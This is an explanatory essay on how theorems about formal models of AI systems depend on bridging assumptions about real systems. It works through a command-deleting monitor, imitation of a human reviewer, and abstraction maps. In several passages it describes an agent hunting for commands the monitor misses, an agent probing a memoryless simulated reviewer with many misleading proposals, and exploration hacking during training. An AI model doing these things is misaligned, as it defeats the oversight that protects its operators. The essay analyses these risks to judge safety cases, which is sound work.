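# Bridging assumptions: how formal models of AI systems are connected to real ones, and how to judge the connection

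## Formal models of AI systems and the assumptions that connect them to reality

A bridging assumption is a claim that a real system satisfies a condition that a mathematical result requires. Engineers rely on such claims whenever they calculate before they build. For example, suppose a lift car and everything in it have a mass of at most 2,000 kilograms, and the motor never accelerates the car upwards at more than 1 metre per second squared. By Newton's second law, the pull on the cable is at most 2,000 × (9.8 + 1) = 21,600 newtons, so a cable that can carry 100,000 newtons will hold. This proof covers every lift that meets the conditions. If people overload the car, the proof is still correct but no longer applies to their lift. The cable may still hold because the margin is wide, but the proof doesn't show that it will.

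The proof no longer guarantees safety if the car is overloaded, or if rust has weakened the cable so that it can no longer hold the 100,000 newtons it could when it left the factory. Engineers check the assumption about the cable's strength by inspecting the cable. They enforce the assumption about the load with a sensor under the floor that stops the motor when the car is too heavy.

AI safety researchers also prove theorems about formal models, which are mathematical descriptions of a system that are precise enough to reason about rigorously. The real systems are trained neural networks that run on physical chips and deal with people. Checking whether such a system meets a theorem's conditions is usually much harder than weighing a lift.

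### The form of the argument

A formal safety argument has three lines:

1. Theorem: in the model, condition A implies safety property S.
2. Bridging assumption: the real system satisfies A, under a stated interpretation.
3. Conclusion: the real system has S.

The interpretation specifies which real thing each symbol stands for. In the lift calculation, the symbol for mass has to cover the car, the passengers and their luggage, and in a tall building also the cable, which may be heavy. Someone who forgets the cable's weight can measure everything else perfectly and still apply the theorem to a lift that violates its assumptions. The safety property also needs an interpretation, because "the pull stays below the limit" has to correspond to something passengers care about.

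A mathematician or a proof-checking program can verify the theorem without looking at a lift, but nobody can verify the bridging assumption without looking at one. If the bridging assumption is false, this argument no longer supports the claim that the system is safe, although the system may still be safe.

### A small guarantee, worked through

Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a system that acts on its own to carry out tasks, run commands on the company's computers. The company wants a monitor that predicts whether each command will delete files outside the agent's own folder. A learning program picks the monitor from a function class, a defined set of functions usually written F. Here F contains a million rules, each of which takes the text of a command and returns either "deletes" or "harmless". The program chooses a rule that correctly labels all of m past commands whose effects the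 company already knows.

How far should the company trust that rule on new commands? Call a rule bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of commands. A bad rule gets one randomly drawn command right with probability less than 1 − ε. It gets m independent commands right with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are |F| rules in the class, so the probability that any bad rule survives the test is at most |F| × e^(−εm). To keep that probability below a chosen level δ, it is enough to have

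m ≥ (ln |F| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With a million rules, and with ε and δ both set at 1 per cent, 1,843 commands are enough. The company can then be 99 per cent confident that a rule that passes the test errs on at most 1 per cent of new commands. This is a guarantee in the sense used here, a proved statement that a safety property holds whenever the model's conditions hold.

Two of those conditions matter most. One is realizability, the assumption that the truth to be learned lies inside the learner's function class. Here it means that some rule among the million is right about every command, which ensures that the program finds at least one rule that fits every example. This assumption can fail because the effect of a command depends on the state of the machine as well as on the text. A folder name, for example, may be a link that points somewhere else. The same text can then be harmless on Monday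 and destructive on Tuesday, and no function of the text alone is right both times. Theorists call this misspecification, meaning that the truth lies outside the class. The company would probably notice in this case, because with enough examples every rule would get something wrong and the program would have nothing to return.

The other condition is that the training commands and the future commands are independent draws from the same distribution. This is doubtful if the company trains the monitor on commands typed by human programmers and then uses it on an AI agent, and even more doubtful if the agent looks for ways past the monitor. An error rate of 1 per cent is an average over the distribution, and an agent that can find the commands in that 1 per cent can use them every time. The company could not detect this problem from the training data. So one false assumption behind a theorem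 can be much harder to discover than another.

Enlarging F makes realizability more plausible but makes a guarantee harder to prove. Neural networks with enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, so a class that rich always contains a function close to the true one. But the number of examples in the formula grows with the size of F. If a class can fit any labelling of any set of examples, no fixed number of them yields a guarantee of this kind across all distributions. Learning theorists describe this as a trade-off between approximation error, the error of the best function in the class, and estimation error, the extra error from choosing a function on limited data.

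### Levels of abstraction

The monitor example describes the agent's commands as text and the monitor as a function. One could describe the same installation quite differently. A level of abstraction is the vocabulary in which someone describes a system, and at least five are in common use for AI:

- Hardware: voltages and memory cells in a chip.
- Network weights: the billions of numbers that training adjusts.
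- Learned function: the mapping from inputs to outputs that those numbers produce, for example from a piece of text to probabilities for the next word.
- Agent: something with goals and beliefs that chooses actions.
- Human overseer: a person who reads the agent's reports and approves or rejects its plans.

Theorems about AI systems tend to describe them at a different level from the evidence. For example, a theorem may describe an agent that maximises expected reward, while an engineer who inspects a trained network sees only its weights. Applying the theorem to the network requires assuming that the network behaves closely enough like the agent. This is also a bridging assumption, although it connects two descriptions of a system rather than a description and the system itself.

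Even a small step between levels can need a bridging assumption. Theorems about neural networks often treat the weights as exact real numbers, but chips store rounded values, so the function the hardware computes differs slightly from the one in the proof. The difference is usually harmless, but a careful argument would state this as an assumption about the hardware and the network.

The levels also explain why formal verification, the practice of proving by machine that a program meets a precise description, covers less than people sometimes hope. Verification could establish that the company's learning program has no bugs and returns a rule that fits all the examples, but not that the examples resemble the commands the agent will issue next month. If they don't, the algorithm's guarantee may not apply, even though the code is correct.

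A guarantee is therefore seldom enough by itself to show that a system is safe. To defend a deployment, developers write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. For the agent above, the case might combine the 1 per cent bound with a record of attempts to fool the monitor and file permissions that limit what any command can delete. The theorem would support one claim in that argument, and each bridging assumption would be a further claim with its own evidence.

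### What a bridging assumption is not

Several other kinds of statement look similar and need different treatment when something goes wrong.

Axioms and definitions are part of the model. For example, "a rule is a function from command texts to the two labels" is a stipulation, so no observation of the company's computers could refute it. Observation could only show that the stipulation was a poor choice for this purpose. The conditions of a theorem cause more confusion, because the same words can state either a condition or a bridging assumption. In the theorem, "the examples are independent" is only supposed, not asserted. When the company asserts it of the log files on its own server, it becomes a bridging assumption and may be false.

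A specification is a statement of what people want from the system. The company specified that no file outside the folder should disappear. Even if every bridging assumption were true and the monitor worked as promised, the agent could still overwrite the customer database with zeros. This would ruin the company but meet the specification, because no file would have disappeared. The fault is in the specification, and more evidence about log files or link structures would not have exposed it.

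Bridging assumptions differ from ordinary empirical predictions in their role in the argument, though many are themselves empirical claims. "The monitor will miss fewer than one command in a hundred next week" is a prediction. The company can test it by counting, and could have made it from last week's record without a theorem. A bridging assumption supplies the condition from which the theorem derives that result. A failed prediction is more informative about such conditions than a successful one. If the theorem is correct and the monitor misses far more commands than predicted, some condition has probably failed. If the monitor does well, the conditions may still be false, and the result may be due to luck or a quiet week.

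The word "bridge" has an older use in the philosophy of science. Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), asked how one scientific theory can be reduced to another when the two use different terms. For example, temperature is a term in thermodynamics but not in the mechanics of particles. To derive the behaviour of gases from mechanics, a physicist needs an additional statement connecting the two vocabularies, namely that the temperature of a gas is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules. Philosophers now call such statements bridge laws. Carl Hempel, in *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966), used "bridge principles" for statements that connect a theory's own terms to terms people already understand and can apply to what they observe.

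Bridge laws and bridge principles are general. For example, they specify what "temperature" corresponds to in any gas of the relevant kind. A bridging assumption is a claim that some condition is met, often by a single system. An example is the assumption that the gas in a particular cylinder is thin enough for the ideal gas law to hold. A physicist can fully accept the bridge law and still be wrong about the gas in the cylinder. In the three-line argument, a bridge principle would help to supply the interpretation, and the bridging assumption would be that condition A is true under that interpretation.

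### Where the phrase comes from

"Bridging assumption" is ordinary English, and other fields use it. In alignment theory it goes back to an exchange between the researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah in the comments on Paul Christiano's essay "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'". Christiano first published the essay on 7 April 2018, but the exchange dates from early 2020, when users of the forum LessWrong were reviewing posts from 2018. Kosoy followed it in February 2020 with a separate essay on why mathematics is useful.

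Christiano had proposed calling an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, even if it makes mistakes. An assistant that buys apples because it mistakenly believes its employer likes them would count as aligned. Kosoy found this definition too vague and too weak to build on. Kosoy's alternative was to design a learning procedure, write down formal assumptions about reality, and prove that under those assumptions the procedure has low regret, meaning that it performs nearly as well as the best available policy. Kosoy said explicitly that the proof could not show that the assumptions were realistic. Showing that would take common sense and knowledge from fields such as physics, cognitive science and experimental machine learning.

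Shah introduced the phrase "bridging assumptions" in a reply to Kosoy, who had sketched a theorem that would require a person thinking for a day to belong to a function class F. Shah agreed that one could always come up with such assumptions "to bridge between levels of abstraction", but expected to find at least one of them implausible.

Kosoy held that builders of very powerful AI need theorems to know what they can infer from their experiments. Shah suspected that theorems about so messy a world will nearly always rest on false assumptions. Their disagreement matters more now because alignment researchers have begun to plan safety cases, including one for training AI systems through debate, around what they call asymptotic guarantees. These are proofs that a training process will produce a system that meets its specification if the process has enough resources, such as good human data,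 training time and network capacity.

Applying the theorem to a particular training run requires bridging assumptions. Someone must argue that the run had enough resources and that it converged on the behaviour the theorem describes. A model might avoid trying certain actions during training, so that the training process cannot reinforce them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. The run would then produce different behaviour from what the theorem describes, even though the proof is correct.

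## A person thinking for a day as a member of a function class

Kosoy's theorem about a person thinking for a day was a reply to a point Shah had made about assumptions. Anyone who wants a proof, Shah argued, can use only assumptions that fit into mathematics, such as a limit on how steeply a function can change. Someone who reasons informally can also assume that a human thinking for a day is safe, and so has a better chance of finding an assumption that is mostly true. Kosoy thought a mathematician could assume the same thing, and sketched an argument with three premises:

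1. The learning theorem: a neural network with a particular architecture and training method can learn any function in a class F to a given accuracy.
2. The membership assumption: a function h represents a human thinking for a day, and h is in F.
3. The safety assumption: h is safe in some formal sense. Kosoy's example was that h computes an action that doesn't lose much long-term value.

If all three hold, a network that has learned to imitate h is also safe, to within the accuracy the learning theorem provides. Kosoy called the example trivial apart from the theorem about networks, and expected more complex settings to give less obvious results.

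### Whether a theorem about networks can mention a person

Shah's first objection was that no combination of the terms used to describe a neural network means "human thinking for a day". A theorem about the system engineers build has to be about a neural network, so its terms are weights, layers and training steps.

Kosoy's construction avoids the problem because the theorem covers every function in F and has no term for a person. The person comes in afterwards, when someone claims that h is one of those functions. Newton's second law has no term for a lift passenger either, and engineers apply it to passengers by assigning them a mass. Kosoy added that choosing a model's basic terms is part of deciding what the theory should prove and what it should assume, a decision every theory requires.

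This answers the objection about vocabulary. Shah then doubted that the assumptions would be plausible. To judge whether they would be, we need to know which function h is.

### What the function takes in and gives out

Suppose the company that lets an AI agent run commands on its computers has an engineer spend a day studying each major change the agent proposes, then approve or reject it. The company records many of these days and trains a network to imitate the engineer.

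A function always returns the same output for the same input, so the input has to include everything that affects the engineer's answer. The text of the proposal is not enough, because the engineer will also search the web, run tests and perhaps phone a colleague, and the results depend on the date and on the state of the company's machines. One remedy is to put copies of all the relevant files into the input and allow the engineer to use nothing else. Another is to treat the day as a sequence of steps, where h takes in everything that has happened so far and returns the next step, such as a search or a line of notes.

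We also have to decide what counts as the output. If it is the engineer's full report, two reports that differ by a comma count as different answers, so F has to capture the engineer's punctuation habits. If it is only "approve" or "reject", the match is easier to achieve, but the company loses the engineer's reasons.

Even in a sealed room, the engineer might approve a proposal on one occasion and reject it on another, so it is more realistic to let h return probabilities. The engineer also changes over time. Someone who has reviewed forty proposals has learned from them or become bored. One fixed h could produce all the examples only if the engineer started every day in the same state of mind, which nobody can arrange. If the company records ten engineers instead, h becomes a mixture, equivalent to picking an engineer at random and letting that person think. An imitator that works step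 by step would have to imitate the same engineer throughout a review, because a review that starts from one engineer's assumptions and ends with another's conclusions may resemble neither engineer's work.

Finally, the company has to specify a distribution of proposals, because the learning theorem, like the monitor's guarantee, covers only the distribution that the examples come from.

### How many recorded days the theorem needs

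The easiest version to analyse has a sealed day, a fixed answer to each proposal, and only "approve" or "reject" as outputs. If F is finite and contains h, the formula for the monitor then applies unchanged, and the company needs

m ≥ (ln |F| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

recorded days, where ε now limits the fraction of new proposals on which the imitator and the engineer disagree. With ε and δ both at 0.01, and 250 working days in a year, the numbers are as follows.

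| Functions in F | Recorded days | Years of work for one engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 2^1,000 | about 70,000 | about 280 |
| 2^1,000,000 | about 69 million | about 277,000 |
| 2^16,000,000,000 | about 1.1 trillion | about 4.4 billion |

Each extra bit of information needed to pick out one function from F requires about 69 more days. A thousand bits is 125 characters of plain text, which hardly seems enough to specify how an engineer judges software. A million bits is roughly 20,000 words, which is more believable but requires a thousand times as much data.

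The last row of the table corresponds to all the ways of setting a billion 16-bit weights. Real networks of that size learn useful things from far less data, so counting functions gives a very pessimistic estimate for them. The formula gives an amount of data that is sufficient but may not be necessary. But a company that wants a guarantee needs a proved bound, and a better bound has to exploit some structure in F. Kosoy suggested a smoothness condition as an illustration. Shah guessed that any such result would either need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of inputs or impose a condition that most real tasks violate. Exponential growth would certainly make the result useless, since dividing each of just 100 inputs into ten intervals gives 10^100 cells. Kosoy agreed that a result of that kind wouldn't count.

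The company can reduce the requirement by starting from a network already trained on a large amount of human writing. F then contains only modifications of that network, and a thousand bits might describe one engineer much more completely. The formula still holds as long as the company fixes F before looking at the recorded days.

Randomness in the engineer's answers further increases the number of days of recordings needed. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses behaviour cloning, which is training a system to predict an expert's recorded actions. It measures the difference between the imitator and the expert by the Hellinger distance, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If the expert is in the class, then with probability at least 1 − δ the squared distance is at most 2 ln(|F|/δ)/n after n recordings. For any measure of quality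 on a scale from 0 to 1, the imitator's average falls short of the expert's by at most the distance. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.01, the squared distance must be at most 0.0001. With 2^1,000 functions, that takes about 14 million days rather than 70,000. The paper also proves that a slower rate of this kind is unavoidable in general when the expert behaves randomly.

### What happens when the person is not in the class

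If the engineer gives only one answer per day, the guarantee weakens gradually when h is outside F. Suppose the best function in F disagrees with the engineer on 3 per cent of proposals. No function in F will fit all the records, but the company can choose the one that fits best. If F has 2^1,000 members, a standard result in learning theory shows that about 14 million days are enough to guarantee, with 99 per cent confidence, that the chosen function's error is at most 4 per cent. This guarantee allows more error and requires more data than the one for h inside F.

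The situation is worse when the imitator has to reproduce a whole day step by step, because each step depends on the earlier ones. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010. Suppose a network makes a mistake on a fraction ε of steps when it continues from the engineer's own notes. When it works alone, it continues from its own notes, so after one mistake it may be in a situation that no recording covers and may then go wrong at every remaining step. A day of T steps has T opportunities for a first mistake, and up to T bad steps can follow each of them, so the expected number of bad steps can grow like T²ε instead of Tε. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 100,000, Tε is 0.01 and T²ε is 10.

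Foster and colleagues showed that this weakness, which for years seemed inherent to learning from recordings, can be avoided if the expert is in the class. They trained the imitator with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it heavily for giving a low probability to a step the expert took. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the shortfall over a whole episode is at most 8R ln(2|F|/δ)/n, where R is the largest possible total score. The number of steps does not appear in this formula, but it can still increase R, if every step adds to the score, or |F|, if the class contains a separate function for each step.

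The imitator and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere in the episode is the same whichever of them is in control. Training on whole episodes keeps that chance small. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the imitator's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the episode. Their simplified experiments with language generation mostly showed the same pattern, though less clearly.

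So membership in F matters more for long tasks than for single decisions. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the target is outside F. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Rohatgi and colleagues constructed cases in which some model in F is within a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the target, but ordinary training picks a model whose squared distance is of order ε²H for texts of H tokens. Ignoring constants, suppose the best model in F has a squared distance of 0.0001 from the engineer. Training might instead return one with a squared distance of 0.1 for reports of 1,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens the guarantee could be worthless, and an engineer's notes for a day could easily be that long.

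Better training can only partly solve this. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the recordings contain enough information to get within a constant factor of the best model, but the known method is too slow to use. In the worst case, any method that adds up a separate loss for each token does worse than the best model by a factor that grows in proportion to H. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can keep this factor constant, even for a simple family of models.

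These are worst cases, and many misspecified classes may behave better. Rohatgi and colleagues also note that ordinary training avoids the problem if the target is close to the class in chi-squared divergence, a stricter measure that can be infinite even when the Hellinger distance is small. This suggests a weaker bridging assumption, that the engineer is close to F in this stricter sense rather than exactly in it. The weaker assumption is more believable, although it is unclear how anyone would measure that closeness for a person.

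Another approach is to let the imitator ask for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator for settings where nobody can reset the environment after a mistake. It keeps a list of models of the person it imitates and updates their probabilities as it watches. At each step, it gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model assigns to it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person to act. In a toy example, an assistant at a travel agency sent restaurant requests for three fussy clients, and the imitator had about half a million models of the assistant. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

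The proofs again require that one of the models on the list is exactly right, an assumption that also appears in Bayesian bounds on the harm an AI system might cause. The list can be infinite, and may even include every program that computes a way of acting. In that case the assumption is very plausible, since it only requires that some program describes the person. But the bound on the imitator's requests for help grows roughly like 1/w⁴, where w is the probability the imitator initially assigns to the right model. If a description of the engineer takes 1,000 bits and w is therefore about 2^−1,000, the bound exceeds 2^4,000. Cohen and colleagues suggest that early training could raise w considerably. They also acknowledge that in many contexts no computational model will match the person exactly. They think it plausible that an approximate model would be good enough, but leave the question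 open.

### Whether a network could represent a day of thought

The membership assumption also depends on what networks can compute. Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed number of layers to produce each new token. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a shallow circuit can reproduce any single pass. A longer input makes this circuit wider but not deeper, so the number of sequential steps stays fixed. Someone who spends a day on a problem may take thousands of steps, each using the result of the last.

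Written reasoning removes much of this limit because the model can read its earlier tokens and continue from them. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that the gain depends on how much the model writes. The model gains little if the number of written steps grows only logarithmically with the input's length. If the number can grow polynomially, transformers of a suitable design can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

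*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a problem that amounts to following a long series of rearrangements of five objects. Small transformers that wrote down the result after each rearrangement were right at every length tested. Erasing this written record before the final answer reduced their accuracy to the level of guessing. Erasing the reasoning of larger public models cut their accuracy on mathematics problems by 52 to 82 percentage points.

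The function h could still belong to a class that transformers compute in one pass, because the limits concern a fixed network as its inputs grow longer, and a day of work has a bounded length. A large enough network could in principle store an answer for every possible day in a lookup table, but F and the number of recordings would then be enormous. A much smaller class of transformers that reason in writing can plausibly come close to h.

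However, that choice of class creates a problem with the data. The guarantees for behaviour cloning apply to steps that appear in the recordings. Recordings of the engineer's day contain searches, commands and notes, but few of the engineer's thoughts. The network would have to develop its own intermediate reasoning, and a theorem about predicting recorded steps doesn't show that training will find reasoning that works.

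Measurements of current systems show that capacity is becoming less of an obstacle. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported rapid gains for public models in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that their update added tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in METR's original set. Models that have to answer at once, without written reasoning, have short horizons, as the theory would suggest. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports horizons of only about three minutes for models such as GPT-5.5 under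 this condition.

Success on long tasks is evidence that networks can do work that takes people hours, but not that h belongs to F. A model succeeds at a task if its result passes a check, and many different results can pass. To imitate h, the model has to do what the engineer would have done, including making the same mistakes. Suppose the engineer wrongly approves one harmful change in fifty. A network that never approves a harmful change would be a better reviewer but a poor imitation. It may well be safe, but Kosoy's argument could not establish this, because the argument derives the network's safety from its resemblance to h. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics also comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards passing a check, rather than from imitation.

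A success rate of 50 per cent is also far below the 99 per cent agreement in the sample-size calculation. It is unclear how far progress on tasks that a program can check carries over to work that is harder to measure. Newsroom America reported that when METR added tasks that need more judgement, its staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

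OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar pattern in work inside one company. By October, agents succeeded at an estimated 35 per cent of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running models.

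The human times are uncertain as well. In a January 2026 version of its task set, METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the rate of growth changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. So the evidence for rapid progress is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of hours.

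### Whether the person is safe

Even if the engineer is always safe, an imitator with a small average error ε on the recordings may be unsafe, for the same reason that the monitor may be. Let D(x) be the probability of proposal x in the recordings and Q(x) its probability in use. If Q(x) is never more than c times D(x), the error in use is at most c × ε. If ε is 0.01 and c is 100, this limit is 1, so there is no useful guarantee. An agent that looks for proposals the imitator wrongly approves could easily make some of them 100 times more common than in the recordings.

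Collecting more recordings is a poor remedy. Suppose one type of proposal makes up a millionth of the distribution, and wrongly approving one would destroy the company's data. To rule out a consistent error on that type, the company would need ε below one in a million. For a class of 2^1,000 functions, that would take about 700 million recorded days.

The same problem affects rare actions. An imitator whose behaviour differs from the engineer's by 1 per cent in total could raise the probability of a particular act from one in a billion to 1 per cent. Cohen and colleagues argue that such a change should cause much more concern than a rise from 1 to 2 per cent, since people may have very good reasons for almost never doing something. They prove that if an event is unlikely enough when the person acts, it stays unlikely when the imitator acts.

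In practice the theorem gives very weak protection, because an event must be extremely improbable to count as "unlikely enough". With the settings of the travel-agency example and equal starting probabilities for all the models, the bound falls below 1, even for a single time step, only for events that the person would cause with a probability of less than about e^(−6 × 10^16). The imitator did far better in the example than the bound guarantees.

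Safety in the theorem is also relative to the person. If the engineer would approve a dangerous proposal, an accurate imitator will approve it too. The safety assumption therefore has to cover every proposal the imitator might receive, including any that would mislead the engineer.

Wei Dai gave reasons to doubt such an assumption in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018). Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and attackers can construct inputs that cause failures. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of similar weaknesses. Even well-intentioned AI systems might give people new powers, or put them in new situations, so quickly that their moral judgement no longer applies or gives more or less random answers. Other systems might manipulate people deliberately. Dai argued mainly by analogy, which doesn't show how easily a careful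 person could be misled in a day. But it does show why a person's good record on ordinary proposals is weak evidence about how they would judge unusual or manipulative ones.

Kosoy's construction may even make manipulation easier, because it uses a fixed function h to represent a person who starts every day in the same state of mind. An agent with access to the imitator could try a thousand versions of a misleading proposal, and the simulated reviewer would have no memory of the earlier ones. Nobody can experiment this way on a real engineer, who becomes suspicious after being fooled once, remembers the trick and warns colleagues.

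The company could try to enforce the safety assumption, as a sensor in a lift enforces its load limit. It might let the imitator decide only on proposals that resemble ones the engineer has handled well, send the rest to a group of people, and limit how often the agent can resubmit a rejected plan. Limiting resubmissions is easy, but sorting the proposals is harder because a manipulative one may look ordinary, and recognising it takes the kind of judgement the company wanted from the engineer.

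## When a high-level description is true of a low-level system

Kosoy's claim that a function can represent a person connects two levels of abstraction, and computer scientists have a standard test for claims of this kind. The test starts from a detailed state of the system and finds the next high-level state in two ways. One is to translate the detailed state into the high-level vocabulary and then take one step of the high-level model. The other is to let the system itself take a step and then translate the result. If the high-level description is true, the two answers are the same.

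The translation is an abstraction map, a rule τ that assigns to each low-level state the high-level state it counts as. If L is the low-level step and H is the high-level step, the test is

τ(L(s)) = H(τ(s)).

When this holds for every state s, mathematicians say that τ commutes with the steps.

### A device with four states

Suppose a device's state is two bits, and τ returns "on" if the first bit is 1 and "off" if it is 0. At each step the device flips its first bit, except in state 11, which does not change. The high-level model is that the device toggles, so "off" should always lead to "on" and "on" to "off".

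| State | Next state | Reading the model predicts | Actual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 10 | on | on |
| 10 | 00 | off | off |
| 01 | 11 | on | on |
| 11 | 11 | off | on |

An exact abstraction must pass the test in every state. This model fails in one of the four, so it is not exact. It could still be an approximate abstraction, which may be wrong by a small amount or in a small share of cases. If the four states are equally likely, this model is wrong in one case out of four.

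"It toggles" is also exactly true on a limited domain. A device that starts in 00 alternates between 00 and 10 forever, so the model is right every time. Adding 01 to this domain would be a mistake, even though 01 passes the test, because the device moves from 01 to 11 and the prediction for the second step is wrong. A domain supports predictions beyond one step only if the system cannot leave it.

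The average error changes over time for the same reason. If the four states are equally likely at the start, after one step the device is in 11 with probability one half, and from then on the test fails half the time. In the worst case the test always fails, because someone who can choose the starting state can choose 11. A shop that replaces faulty devices may care only about the average, but someone who relies on the device to switch off a saw needs to know that it will never reach 11.

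### Refinement and sound abstraction

Programmers often write the high-level description first, as a specification, and then ask whether a more detailed design implements it. In *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, Abadi and Lamport (1988) say that it does if the specification allows every externally visible behaviour that the design allows. One way to prove this is to find a refinement mapping, a function from low-level to high-level states that preserves the visible part and turns every low-level step into either a permitted high-level step or no change. A simulation is a looser version that uses a relation instead of a function. If the two systems are in related states and the low-level one takes a step, the high-level one must be able to respond in a way that keeps their states related.

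The phrase "no change at all" matters for the four-state device. Starting from 01, the device shows off, then on forever. Under this definition each repeated "on" counts as a pause, so the device never makes a forbidden step. It violates only the requirement that it eventually turn off again. In computer science this is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens, while a safety property requires that something bad never happens. A refinement proof that covered only safety properties in this sense would accept a device that can stick at "on".

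A correct design may also have no refinement mapping, so failing to find one does not show that the description is false. In Abadi and Lamport's example, a specification has an internal clock but shows only the clock's last bits. A device that alternates between 0 and 1 can implement it, but no function can recover the full time from a single bit. The programmer can fix this by adding a history variable, which records past steps without affecting what the device does. Other cases need a prophecy variable, which predicts a later choice. Abadi and Lamport proved that, under three conditions on the specifications, adding such variables always makes a mapping possible. Manolios later removed those conditions by defining refinement through a kind of simulation.

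Patrick and Radhia Cousot's abstract interpretation, which dates from 1977, takes a different approach to imperfect descriptions. The high-level model may give a set of possible next states, as long as the set includes everything the real system could do:

τ(L(s)) ∈ H(τ(s)).

An abstraction with this property is sound. One sound model of the device is "off leads to on, and on leads to either". This is true in all four states, and it proves that the device never shows "off" twice in a row. A device that starts in 00 will turn off again, but the model can't prove this, so a program that used the model to check for devices stuck at "on" would raise a false alarm. *Abstract Interpretation*, an introduction to the method, explains that no tool can always finish and avoid both missed errors and false alarms on all programs, but that tools for particular families of programs have come close. Some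 proposals for safe AI would similarly verify that a world model is a sound abstraction of physics.

### Swapping parts of a computation

Nobody writes a specification for the inside of a neural network. Researchers train the network and then guess which algorithm it has learned. Comparing outputs is not enough to test the guess, because different algorithms can give the same answers. Causal abstraction, which Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern developed in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), also compares what happens when someone interferes with the computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

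τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here i is a change to the low-level system (the network), and ω translates it into a change to the high-level model (the algorithm). If we change the network, run it and translate the result, we must get the same answer as if we make the corresponding change to the algorithm and run that. In a constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm also corresponds to a separate group of low-level variables.

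The company's monitor predicts whether a command will delete files outside the agent's folder. Suppose an engineer thinks it computes two intermediate facts, D (the command deletes something) and O (its target is outside the folder), and returns "deletes" only if both are true. One command deletes a file inside the folder, so D is true and O is false. Another reads a file outside the folder, so D is false and O is true. The monitor labels both commands harmless.

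In an interchange intervention, the engineer copies O from the second run into the first. In the algorithm, D and O are now both true, so the answer becomes "deletes". In the network, the engineer records the activations (the numbers its neurons produce) that supposedly represent O during the second run, pastes them into the first run, and lets it finish. If the network also returns "deletes", the hypothesis has passed a fairly demanding test, since neither command produces that answer by itself.

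Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats a score of 100 per cent as exact abstraction and anything lower as approximate. In practice, the score covers only a sample of swaps. If 1,000 random swaps all succeed, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of swaps from the same distribution would fail. But as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out, the theory does not specify which interventions to test. For example, testing the four-state device only from 00 would give the description "it toggles" a perfect score.

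The engineer also has to find O. Trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information. Geiger and others had earlier trained a network to recognize when two pairs of objects are either both equal or both unequal. They could not assign the algorithm's variables to separate groups of neurons, but they could assign them to separate groups of weighted combinations of neurons, which they found by rotating the space of activations. Their method, distributed alignment search, trains the rotation so that swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. Training makes the search practical, but it also means that the researcher chooses the map to make the test succeed.

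### Why unrestricted maps make the test trivial

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that, by a loose enough standard, every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Because a rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, we can define A as the states it is in during odd-numbered seconds and B as the states it is in during even-numbered seconds. By these definitions, the rock runs a program that alternates between A and B.

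A similar trick works on the four-state device if we add a counter that goes up by one at every step and have τ return "on" when the counter is odd. "It toggles" is then exactly true from every starting state, even though τ ignores both of the original bits. Without the counter, no map could make "it toggles" true everywhere, because the device never leaves 11 and so the translation of that state can't change.

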